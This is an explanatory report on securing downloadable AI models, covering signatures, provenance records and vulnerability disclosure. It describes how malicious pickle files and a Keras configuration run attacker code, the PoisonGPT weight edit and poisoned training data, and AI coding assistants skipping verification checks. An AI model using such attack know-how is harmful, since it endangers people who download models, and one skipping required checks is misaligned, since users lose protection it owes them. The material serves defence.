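# Model signing, provenance records and vulnerability disclosure for AI: the standards and the disputes

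## AI model files, the ways they are attacked, and who writes the rules

Many developers publish their AI models as files that anyone can download. Companies, university labs and hobbyists run these files on their own machines, often change them, and sometimes put the changed copies online. Websites that host models are called model hubs. The largest, Hugging Face, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for working out which models descend from which.

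People who use these files face some old software security problems. They cannot tell by looking at a file whether it is the one its maker released or what went into it, and they may not know whom to tell if they find a security hole. For ordinary programs, publishers attach digital signatures, build systems record what went into a program (its provenance), and people who find holes follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling the supplier first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. Industry groups and standards bodies are now adapting these practices to AI models, but they disagree about how far the practices apply, and in particular about what a user should be able to check about a model and what should happen when someone finds a flaw in one.

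### What a user downloads

The files of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are typical. *Qwen2.5-7B Files*, a page from the language-model toolkit PaddleNLP, lists fourteen. Four hold the weights, the learned numbers the model uses to compute its output, and total about 14.2 GB. The other ten total roughly 11 MB.

Those ten files matter more than their size suggests. One of them, config.json, is only 680 bytes long. It describes the model's architecture, including the number of layers and the vocabulary size, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. An index file records which weight file holds each piece of the model. The tokenizer files contain the rules for splitting text into the units the model reads, and usually also the chat template, which turns a conversation into a single input. Someone who edits the template changes what the model receives on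 every turn without changing any of the 14.2 GB of weights.

Some repositories also include Python code, which *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) lists as optional. Others offer only an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to somebody else's weights. "Model artifact" is the general term for any such file or set of files, whether weights, configuration, tokenizer, adapter, or a smaller copy of the whole model.

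### From developer to application

Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that most people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy rather than the developer's files. In a quantized copy, someone has converted the weights to lower-precision numbers so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A common 4-bit version stores each weight as a code, a whole number from 0 to 15, with two codes to a byte. The weights are grouped into small blocks, each with its own scale, and the program recovers a weight approximately by multiplying its code by the scale. With a scale of 0.02, an original weight of 0.137 is stored as 7 and recovered as 0.14.

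Qwen2.5-7B has a well-documented line of descent, part of which *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) uses as its illustration. Alibaba trained the base model and then fine-tuned it, training it further on instructions and good answers, to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Up to here one company holds everything. Then the files start to move:

1. Alibaba uploads the model to Hugging Face. From now on a user depends on the hub to serve the same bytes.
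2. An independent publisher with the account name bartowski downloads the instruct model, converts it to GGUF (the usual format for quantized copies) and quantizes it.
3. bartowski uploads the new files, under the bartowski name, to the same hub.
4. An application downloads one of them, typically through llama.cpp or Ollama, two free programs for running models locally. If the application's maker ships the model inside a product, there is a fifth hand-over, to the customer.

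Even if Alibaba had signed its weights, the signature would not match bartowski's file, because quantization changed the contents. Liu and Tsai write that whoever quantizes a model implicitly claims that the copy is faithfully derived from the original, and that in general no cryptographic link lets anyone else confirm this.

A mismatch between two publishers' copies of a model is not evidence of tampering, so users cannot check a file by comparing copies either. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular models in them, 61 came from at least two publishers. In 738 cases, different publishers offered the same model at the same quantization setting, and in 724 of those (98.1%) they had no identical file in common. The causes are mostly innocent, such as different calibration data or a different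 order of metadata.

Hugging Face (2026) says in its spring report on open-source AI that these middlemen, who quantize, adapt and redistribute models, now steer much of what typical users can run. Independent developers' share of downloads on the hub rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to the same report. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, names Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models. Uploaders can name a repository's parent model in a metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* cites a count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models on the hub had no documented parent.

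### Files that run code and files that hold numbers

The most direct way to attack someone who downloads a model is with a file that runs the attacker's code as it loads. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, makes this easy. For years it was the usual format for storing model weights in PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework.

A pickle file is a list of small instructions. Python follows them in order and rebuilds the saved object on a stack, a pile of values from which each instruction takes what it needs. Most instructions do simple things, such as pushing a number or filling a list. But the GLOBAL instruction can fetch a function from any Python module on the machine, and REDUCE calls that function with arguments from the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about the shortest malicious example, in which GLOBAL fetches posix.system, which runs operating-system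 commands, and REDUCE passes it the attacker's command. In a demonstration in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the doctored file prints a taunt and then returns the expected data. A real attacker would leave out the taunt, so the victim might notice nothing. Python's documentation warns that the pickle module is not secure.

Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove the problem. A safetensors file opens with a header of at most 100 MB that gives the name, shape and position of each array of numbers. The numbers themselves follow, and the file contains no instructions for the loading program to follow. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the library early on, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the result satisfied the three organisations behind the audit. Safetensors is now the default on the hub, and it has belonged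 to the PyTorch Foundation since April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). GGUF is also a format for data, not instructions.

Pickle is still in use, though. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were at most a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%) of the repositories, including files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. An earlier study, *PickleBall* (2025), tracked the hub up to March 2025 and found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still growing. The two studies used different samples, so together they do not show a clear trend. The 9.3% also excludes repositories more than a year old, and old models stay in use.

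One defence is for the hub to scan pickle files before anyone loads them. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared five model hubs and found that only Hugging Face documents any scanning of uploaded files. PickleScan, the tool that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%) in a test by Qin and colleagues. The scanner also missed two malicious models that the security company ReversingLabs found on the hub, probably because their maker had compressed them in an unusual way (CyberScoop, *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*). Hugging Face removed them soon after the report.

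A model stored in a safe file format can still be unsafe. Python code that comes with the model can run when it is loaded, whatever format the weights are in; *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this problem. An attacker can also change the weights themselves. In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, researchers edited an open model so that it gave a false answer about the first moon landing, and uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real publisher's. Google argued in a 2023 post on its security blog that inspecting a model is not enough to reveal this sort of change, and that users need to know where the model came from.

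### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With SHA-256, the most common method, the fingerprint of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The fingerprint of a 3.7 GB weight file is the same length as the fingerprint of "hello", and changing any byte of the file changes its fingerprint.

A hash alone is better at detecting accidental changes than deliberate ones. If the hub displays the hash next to the file, someone who breaks into the hub can replace both. Public-key signatures let the publisher vouch for the hash in a way that an intruder cannot imitate. The publisher holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have.

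In a toy example of the arithmetic, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4.

- To sign, the publisher raises 4 to the power 7, which is 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
- To check, a user raises 16 to the power 3, which is 4,096, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4. The user also computes the hash of the downloaded file. If it is 4, the file is the one that the publisher signed.

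If an attacker alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the check fails, and the attacker needs the private key to make a signature that works for 5. Anyone could find the private key in this example, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the 7 can be worked out from those factors. Real keys of this kind use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no published method can factor in practice. Many current tools use elliptic curves instead, but the two keys play the same roles.

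A public key is a number, and nothing in it shows whether it belongs to Alibaba or to someone posing as Alibaba. A certificate states that a key belongs to a particular name. It is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose own public key the user's software already has. Web browsers check banks' websites in this way. In its 2023 post, Google recommended Sigstore, a set of free tools that ties a signature to an ordinary login so that publishers don't have to guard a key for years. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation published a signature format for models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

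Signing establishes who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. A malicious publisher can still validly sign a malicious model. Hugging Face notes on its page about pickle files that a signed upload guarantees where the file came from, not that it is safe.

### How an ordinary software disclosure runs

Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, has a "safe mode" to stop model files from running code. Digregorio and colleagues found a way around it. A Keras model file is an archive containing a configuration in JSON, a text format for data. The configuration could name subprocess.run, Python's function for starting other programs, as if it were a layer of the network. Keras checked that the name pointed to a function and then called that function while loading the file.

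The researchers sent a report to Google's open-source security team, which handles vulnerability reports for Keras. The supplier then triages the report by trying to reproduce the problem and deciding whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Keras vulnerability scored 7.3 out of 10 for severity. An embargo follows, during which the finder keeps the problem confidential while the supplier works on a fix. Its length depends on custom and negotiation; CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long used 45 days as its default. The fix came in Keras 3.9, which lets model files import only from a short list of trusted modules.

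The flaw also received a CVE ID, CVE-2025-1550. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability its own ID, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Most IDs come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign them within a stated scope. The CNA is often the supplier itself, and for Keras it was Google. The CNA with the closest scope gets the first chance to assign an ID. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher-level body must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, have another CNA assign the ID. The last step is an advisory, a public notice of which versions are affected and what to install.

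This procedure tends to stall at triage. Digregorio and colleagues later found that Keras silently ignored safe mode for files in an older format. Google's team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and explained that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. The researchers then went to the Keras maintainers, who fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3, and it received a CVE ID. The two teams treated the report differently because they disagreed about what protection safe mode was supposed to provide. Both flaws were in software that loads models. Whether a model itself should ever get a CVE ID is a separate dispute.

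### Who writes the rules

No single body is in charge. Some organizations issue standards (exact specifications that different programs can follow), some issue guidance, and some write software. Most in the upper half of the table deal with what a user can check, and most in the lower half deal with how flaws are handled.

| Body | Remit | What it issues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF | Open-source security, under the Linux Foundation; home of the OMS format | Standards, guidance, software |
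| Sigstore | OpenSSF project for signing; runs a certificate authority and a public log of signatures | Software |
| CoSAI at OASIS | Industry coalition on the security of AI systems | Guidance |
| OWASP CycloneDX | Bills of materials (lists of components), including the ML-BOM for models | Standards, software |
| SPDX | The Linux Foundation's bill-of-materials format, with fields for models and datasets | Standards |
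| IETF | Internet protocols, including formats for signed statements | Standards |
| CVE Program | Public IDs for vulnerabilities | Standards (rules that bind its CNAs) |
| CERT/CC | Coordination between finders and suppliers | Guidance, some software |
| NIST | US standards agency; secure development, National Vulnerability Database | Standards, guidance |
| CISA | US cybersecurity agency and long-time funder of the CVE Program | Guidance |
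| ETSI | European standards, including baseline security requirements for AI | Standards |
| ISO | International standards, including (with the IEC) those for receiving and handling vulnerability reports | Standards |

The same companies appear in several rows. Google promoted Sigstore for models, assigns the CVE IDs for Keras, and announced the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in July 2024. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) names Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the other founders. CoSAI now has four workstreams, including one on the software supply chain, and anyone can take part in the technical work for free.

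A well-known organization's name on a document can also suggest more agreement than there is. The IETF draft on attesting an AI model's life cycle, which Liu and Tsai discuss, is an individual Internet-Draft. Anyone may submit one, and such drafts have no standing as IETF standards.

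## The case for signing finished models

The engineers behind OMS want developers to sign a model as soon as they finish training it, and everyone who handles it afterwards to check the signature every time they use it. Mihai Maruseac of Google, who leads the project, gives this rule in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company, built the signing software together within OpenSSF, and CoSAI recommends it.

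Their argument starts with the risk that somebody could alter a model's files at any hand-over between developer and application. In Google's account, if a model is signed during training, the hub can check the signature when the model arrives, the application's maker can check it before deployment, and any other team can check it before training the model further. When version 1.0 of the software came out in April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) complained in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face showed that an uploaded model was the one its developer had meant to release.

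An intruder at the hub cannot sign as the developer, so a user who checks the signature doesn't have to trust the hub. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) even calls the risk of tampering there "completely eliminated". Recording a file's hash on first download gives less protection. Nesbitt's *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) explains that the hash shows that the bytes have not changed since then, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* adds that more is at stake now that models act as agents, because a tampered model may have access to outside systems.

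Google's one condition is that nobody has compromised the training systems. An intruder there could alter the model before anyone signs it.

### How an OMS signature is made

An OMS signature covers a model's whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and a free Python package called model-signing produces it in five steps:

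1. The software hashes every file in the folder. By default it skips only the files that belong to git, the version-control system, according to Sigstore's documentation. It can cut a very large file into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It lists the path and hash of each file in a manifest.
3. It wraps the manifest in an in-toto statement. in-toto is a general framework for signed claims about software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject (the files it is about, with their hashes), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the details of the claim).
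4. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in a simple envelope format called DSSE.
5. It adds whatever a user will need for the check, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves the result as a separate file, usually named model.sig.

The signature is detached, so signing leaves the model's files unchanged and works the same way for safetensors, GGUF, pickle or any later format.

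A signed manifest lets users check only the files they need and still shows which files belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the problems with two more obvious ways to sign a model. If the developer signs each file separately, someone can combine the configuration from one release with the weights from another, and every signature will still be valid. If the developer packs all the files into one block and signs that, a user who needs only some of them has to download them all to check any of them.

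Signing only the weights leaves the rest of a release unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other small files that signers often leave out. Signing the whole release would prevent that attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so because they treat templates and configuration as freely editable.

CoSAI considered several other formats for the manifest, including SPDX and the format used for container images, and found that they do more than a model signature needs. It also rejected putting the signature inside the model file, since every model format would then need its own changes. These reasons are sensible, but CoSAI's endorsement is not independent, because Maruseac was an editor of its paper and two of his co-authors on the OMS announcement contributed to it.

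### A model with three files

Suppose a toy model has three files, each containing a single letter, so that anyone can recompute the hashes. The configuration contains "a", the tokenizer "b" and the weights "c". The developer signs the manifest and uploads everything. Later an intruder at the hub changes the tokenizer's "b" to "d".

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
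|---|---|---|
| config.json | ca978112... | ca978112... |
| tokenizer.json | 3e23e816... | 18ac3e73... |
| model.safetensors | 2e7d2c03... | 2e7d2c03... |

The user's software first checks the signature on the statement. It passes, because the intruder has not changed the manifest. The software then hashes the three files on disk and compares them with the manifest. The tokenizer doesn't match, so the whole model fails verification, even though the weights are intact.

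The intruder might try to cover this up by writing 18ac3e73 into the manifest, but then the signature on the statement fails. Deleting model.sig leaves the model unsigned, which warns only a user who expected a signature. The intruder could also re-sign the altered model with their own key. The new signature then verifies, and the user will notice the change only by checking who signed.

Red Hat tried a simple version of this on IBM's Granite 3.2 model with 2 billion parameters. After signing the model folder and confirming that it passed verification, Red Hat deleted config.json and ran the check again. The check failed with the message "Signature mismatch".

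### Keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS lets the signer choose the key. The options differ mostly in what the signer must protect and what the user must know beforehand.

| Option | What the signer protects | What the user needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | A private key | The public key, from a source the user trusts | Nothing ties the key to a name |
| Self-signed certificate | A private key | A copy of the certificate | Only the signer vouches for the name on it |
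| Certificate from an authority | A private key | The authority's own certificate | A thief who gets the key can sign as the developer |
| Sigstore keyless signing | A login account | The signer's login name and login provider | Signing depends on Sigstore's online services |

Google recommends keyless signing as the default, while NVIDIA uses a certificate for its own models. Traditional methods such as certificates suit networks cut off from the internet, and a signer can keep the private key in a hardware device to make it harder to steal.

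"Keyless" is a slightly misleading name, since there is a key, but it exists only briefly. Suppose a developer signs as releases@example.org. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and the package's documentation describe the procedure:

1. The software opens a login page at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After the login, that company issues an identity token, a short signed message confirming who logged in. An automated training job can get a token as well, from a service such as GitHub Actions.
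2. The software creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the key to releases@example.org and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The software signs the in-toto statement and throws the private key away.
4. It enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. A transparency log is a public record that people can add to but not rewrite. The software receives a proof that the entry is in the log and stores it in model.sig with the certificate.

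A year later the certificate has long expired, but the log entry shows that the developer signed while it was valid. The user's software checks that entry along with the signature and the hashes.

The log also helps a company find out if a rogue employee or a thief has signed a malicious model with its login, because the entry is public, but someone has to check. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells signers to watch the log for their own identity, though Sigstore was still developing the tool for this when that version came out in October 2025. A developer can still sign two versions of a model and give them to different people, but the log makes it hard to do so without leaving a trace. Google's claim that with the log any user would get exactly the same model is therefore too strong.

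Keyless signing also makes the login token worth stealing. A stolen token should be useful only for as long as the thief can get certificates with it, and each certificate should stop working within minutes. On 3 December 2026 the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that removed this limit, in *No, not RSA-2048*. It concerned Ed25519, a common signature method. An Ed25519 signature consists of two values, R and S, and the check is whether

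S × B = R + h × A

where B is a fixed point on a curve, A is the signer's public key and h is a number computed partly from the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. If A is zero, h × A is zero for every message, so one fixed signature is valid for all of them.

This alone would have left the ten-minute limit in place, but Sigstore also accepts a timestamp as proof of when someone signed. The timestamp covers the signature, which in this case never changes. An attacker with one stolen token could get a certificate for the zero key, have the signature timestamped within the ten minutes, and then reuse it on new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for their Go, Rust and Python software the same day. The model-signing package uses the Python version.

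### What CoSAI asks of producers, users and hubs

CoSAI's governing board approved *Signing ML Artifacts* on 29 September 2025. It asks producers to sign every artifact they make, including fine-tuned, distilled and quantized versions, as early as possible and at the latest when they store the model in a hub. CoSAI thinks a second signed statement at publication is also worthwhile, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. The publishers of quantized copies whom Liu and Tsai discuss would count as producers, but their signatures would show only who converted the model, not whether the conversion was faithful.

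To check a signed model, users should first confirm that their organization trusts the signer, then verify the files, and then compare any other signed information with the organization's policy. A policy can also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files. CoSAI wants users to check the model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

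Hubs should check signatures between upload and download. They may reject a model whose signature is invalid or whose folder contains files missing from the manifest. CoSAI concedes that this adds little for users, who should be checking signatures anyway, but it helps the hub protect its own systems.

Behind these duties is what CoSAI calls the claimant model. A signed statement is a claim by a named party, and users decide whose claims to believe. The claim can be that a model has a certain hash, that somebody made it by a certain process, or that it reached a certain score on a test. A party that turns out to have made a false claim loses credibility for the next one. CoSAI sorts organizations' use of such claims into three maturity levels:

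| Level | What signing covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files and the identity of their creator |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links from the model to the signed models and other components it depends on |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Detailed records of how the model was made, which software can check against a policy |

OMS as published in 2025 provides the first level. Its manifest can list datasets alongside the model, and the format has room for other information, but its makers described support for that as future work. The levels also come with no test of whether an organization has reached one. They are short descriptions in a document that OASIS classes as outside its standards track, so what CoSAI says producers and users "must" do is not binding.

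A signature can help a producer show that somebody else altered a model, but if the model was already faulty when it left the producer, the signature helps prove that too. CoSAI therefore overstates the legal benefit by telling producers that signing makes them immune to claims of negligence or liability when something fails.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes on NGC, its own hub, since March 2025. Signed models have a "Signed" badge on their pages, and users can download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate to verify the files themselves. NVIDIA signs these models even when someone else developed them. For example, its announcement shows the badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. A user who verifies that copy can confirm that NVIDIA released the files, but has to trust NVIDIA that they are faithful to Meta's.

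Kaggle, which Google owns, is a less clear case. In July 2025 OpenSSF wrote that it had integrated OMS into Kaggle, but in the same article it called the work a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, people uploaded models as usual and Kaggle signed them in the background with the uploader's Kaggle identity, then verified the signature and displayed the result. OpenSSF does not say how many models were signed this way or give a date for a general launch.

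IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore's keyless method. IBM's undated page *Signature verification* calls this an experimental feature that might change in ways that break existing uses. Google presented version 1.0 of the signing package as its first stable release, but six months later version 1.1.1 was still labeled "Alpha" in its package metadata.

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that Hugging Face checks OMS signatures on upload or shows their status on model pages. In April 2025, Red Hat mentioned integration with Hugging Face only as a future possibility. Publishers can add a model.sig file to their repositories without the hub's help, and users can check it with the free software, but users need to know that the file is there and how to use it.

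No published figure shows how many models on Hugging Face have an OMS signature, or what share of major open-weight releases do. NVIDIA and IBM are the documented signers. No similar announcement has been found from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta or Mistral, although people from Meta contributed to the specification. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that they don't sign, since a developer can add a signature file without announcing it. Searching the most popular repositories for signature files could settle the question fairly easily.

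Even less is known about how many people verify the signatures that exist. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that some producers had adopted signing, but that enforcement on the systems that download and run models "remains manual". The study concerns KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of servers. By default, KServe downloads a model from storage or a hub and starts it without verifying anything. Kliukovkin's proposal to add OMS checks was under review in July 2026. Red Hat sells a product with an add-on that checks OMS signatures before a model starts, but operators have to mark the workloads it should cover.

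Evidence from software installation suggests that publishing signatures does not by itself lead anyone to check them. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six AI models, in two coding tools, on installing research software. None of them ran a verification command in any setup. The study concludes that the check has to be built into the tool, since neither the models nor the tools added one unprompted. The study tested ordinary software packages, so the result may not carry over exactly to people downloading models, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to check more often.

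Package registries, the sites from which programmers download code libraries, had the same problem and have partly solved it by changing the defaults. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, has an old signing scheme that its own guide describes as rarely used. When npm, the main JavaScript registry, introduced signed build information in April 2023, publishers had to request it. Since July 2025, npm has generated it automatically for those who publish through its newer, password-free method. The Kaggle prototype follows the same idea, and Sigstore hopes that machine learning frameworks will one day automatically sign a model whenever a developer saves it.

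### The cost of hashing very large models

A computer has to read every byte of a model to verify it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) object in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that this takes several minutes for a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor and can take tens of minutes for one close to 1 TB. A company that checks dozens of models a day would need hours of computing time. Spoczynski and Melara worry that developers will skip the check to save time.

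For a first download this worry is mostly misplaced. Kliukovkin measured how long it takes to fetch files of three sizes with and without a SHA-256 check. The smallest download took only seconds, too short for a reliable comparison, but the other two give a clear answer:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
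| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash data much faster than it arrived. Hashing afterwards added 53% for the larger file, because the computer had to read all 140 GB from disk again. The test machine had a fairly slow disk, and hashing during the download might add more on faster storage, where the processor would spend less time waiting. Kliukovkin did not measure the signature check itself, which for keyless signing can involve contacting Sigstore's servers.

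The delay is harder to avoid if users verify a model every time they load it, as Maruseac's rule requires, because they can't do the hashing while the model downloads. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model of about 8.6 GB, takes up to 26 seconds on a processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, 100 GB would take about five minutes, which fits Spoczynski and Melara's estimate.

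Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, does the hashing on the graphics chip (GPU) that will run the model. An ordinary hash function works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a GPU's thousands of small processors are of little help. Sentry instead uses a Merkle tree. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block independently. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash remains, which will change if any block changes.

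The fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the processor in the main tests. The 269 figure is for the hash function SHA-3. The gain was smaller with SHA-256, the example OpenSSF and NVIDIA give for OMS, because modern processors have special instructions for it. The best SHA-256 result across four GPUs was about 52 times the processor's speed, which would still cut five minutes to a few seconds if it held for large models. But the largest model in the tests was GPT2-XL, and today's large open models are hundreds of times its size and run on several GPUs at once. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA's chips.

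A Merkle tree produces a different hash from ordinary SHA-256 for the same file, so a user can't use one to check an existing OMS signature unless the publisher has signed the tree's hash too. The small text files that never reach the GPU would still need an ordinary check.

Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose a similar system for Intel's GPUs and aim for less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would mean hashing more than 1 TB per second, which is roughly the fastest a GPU can read its memory by their own figures. Their better argument for using the GPU is security. If the CPU verifies a model and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine can alter it in between. Verifying the model on the GPU would close that gap, but the full protection they describe depends on secure connections between CPU and GPU that Intel had not yet delivered when they wrote.

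So the time verification takes is a poor reason not to verify a download. It is an obstacle to verifying a very large model every time it starts, and nobody has yet measured how much GPUs would reduce that time for models of that size.

### Knowing which signer to expect

In the three-file example, an intruder who signed the altered model afresh passed every test except the comparison of names, which requires the user to know the right name already. The signing package has default settings for making a signature but none for checking one because, according to its documentation, there are no sensible defaults. Someone who imitates a publisher's name, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration, can use an ordinary Google account to give the doctored model a valid signature.

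OMS has no directory that links developers to their signing identities, so each publisher has to announce its own. IBM tells users to expect an address at ibm.com and a login service run by IBM. Its page gives the address once in lower case and once with capitals, which a program that compares text exactly would treat as two different signers. NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from NGC, the hub that also supplies the model. That is reasonable if the model came from somewhere else, but a first-time user who gets both from NGC is still trusting the hub.

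Linux distributions avoid the difficulty because the operating system comes with the distribution's keys, so users never choose a signer. A small group of approved packagers supplies the software, whereas anyone with an account can upload to a model hub.

One answer is for the hub to handle identities, as in the Kaggle prototype, where it confirmed who the uploader was and let only authorized people sign for an organization. Users would see a "signed" label and wouldn't need to know anyone's login. This would probably stop most impersonation of well-known companies, and it is the only proposal so far that requires nothing from individual users. But it brings back the dependence on the hub that signing was supposed to end, since an intruder who controls the hub's login system can create signatures in anyone's name. Sigstore accepts this and lets users either trust the hub's label or run the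 check themselves. The log would at least keep a record of the false signatures.

CoSAI's answer works better for companies. A security team decides once which signers to trust and writes them into a policy, which software applies to every model. Kliukovkin points out that a list of trusted signers is not enough, because every model a trusted developer has ever signed will pass. An attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version with a known defect, or a different model by the same developer. His design for KServe therefore lets operators specify the model and, where possible, its version as well as the signer, and it refuses to start a model whose signature is missing. His proposal leaves open how to ensure that a signed model is also the latest one.

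## The case for signed records of how a model was made

An OMS signature covers a model's finished files, but it gives no information about the training data, the starting model or the training code. Supporters of provenance records want developers to sign statements about these too. Google argued for this in its 2023 post by comparing training, which turns data and code into a model, to a software build, which turns source code and libraries into a program. In both cases users are trusting every input, so they should be able to find out what the inputs were.

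Many of the people who hold this view also work on model signing, and they see provenance records as the next step.

### Finding every model trained on a bad dataset

The strongest argument for these records is that they help identify which models are affected after something goes wrong. Suppose a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, meaning that an attacker has planted examples in it to make models misbehave. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) proposes combining signatures, build records, bills of materials and model cards (the descriptions that publishers write for their models) in GUAC, a tool for analyzing such records. A company could then find out which of its models were trained on the poisoned dataset, ideally before putting them to use. Google similarly argues that if a training framework turns out to have a vulnerability, the records show which models need retraining.

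Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset of image links, and its publisher took it offline in December 2023. A developer with no record of its training data would have had to search old files and ask its engineers to find out which models it had trained on LAION-5B.

An invented example shows how a search of the records would work. A company fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer customers' questions and calls the result helpdesk-7b. The signed record contains these entries:

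| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | helpdesk-7b, hash 9a41... |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hash 60c2... |
| Dataset | tickets-2025, hash 17be..., the company's own support tickets |
| Dataset | forum-qa version 3, hash d308..., public |
| Training job | Job 4412, training script 2.1, company cluster, 3 March 2026 |

In May, the publisher of forum-qa withdraws version 3 because it is poisoned. The company searches its records for d308... and finds helpdesk-7b. It then looks for models that name helpdesk-7b as their base, and repeats this with each new result until nothing more turns up. The company has four models:

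| Model | Base model | Datasets in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpdesk-7b | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | tickets-2025, forum-qa | Affected |
| helpdesk-7b-4bit | helpdesk-7b | None | Affected through its base model |
| billing-7b | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | tickets-2025 | No match |
| sales-7b | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not stated | Unknown |

The search finds the quantized copy only because its record names its parent. It can't clear sales-7b, because a blank field might mean that there was no other data or that nobody recorded it. Even the result for billing-7b covers only the fine-tuning, and Alibaba may have collected the same forum posts when it trained Qwen.

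A search by hash alone would also miss any model whose developer removed duplicates from forum-qa before training, because the cleaned file has a different hash. The record therefore needs the dataset's name and version too, and a link from any cleaned copy to its source. Once the company has a list of affected models, it still has to test or retrain them.

### What each format records

Four formats could hold the record for helpdesk-7b, and they partly overlap.

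| Format | What it records | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto attestation | Any signed claim about a file | The in-toto project, under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation |
| SLSA provenance | How a build ran: the system that ran it, its settings, its inputs and its output | OpenSSF |
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | The models, datasets, software and configuration that make up a model or AI system | OWASP, with Ecma International, which publishes it as the standard ECMA-424 |
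| SPDX 3, AI and Dataset profiles | Much the same inventory, with its own fields for models and datasets | The Linux Foundation |

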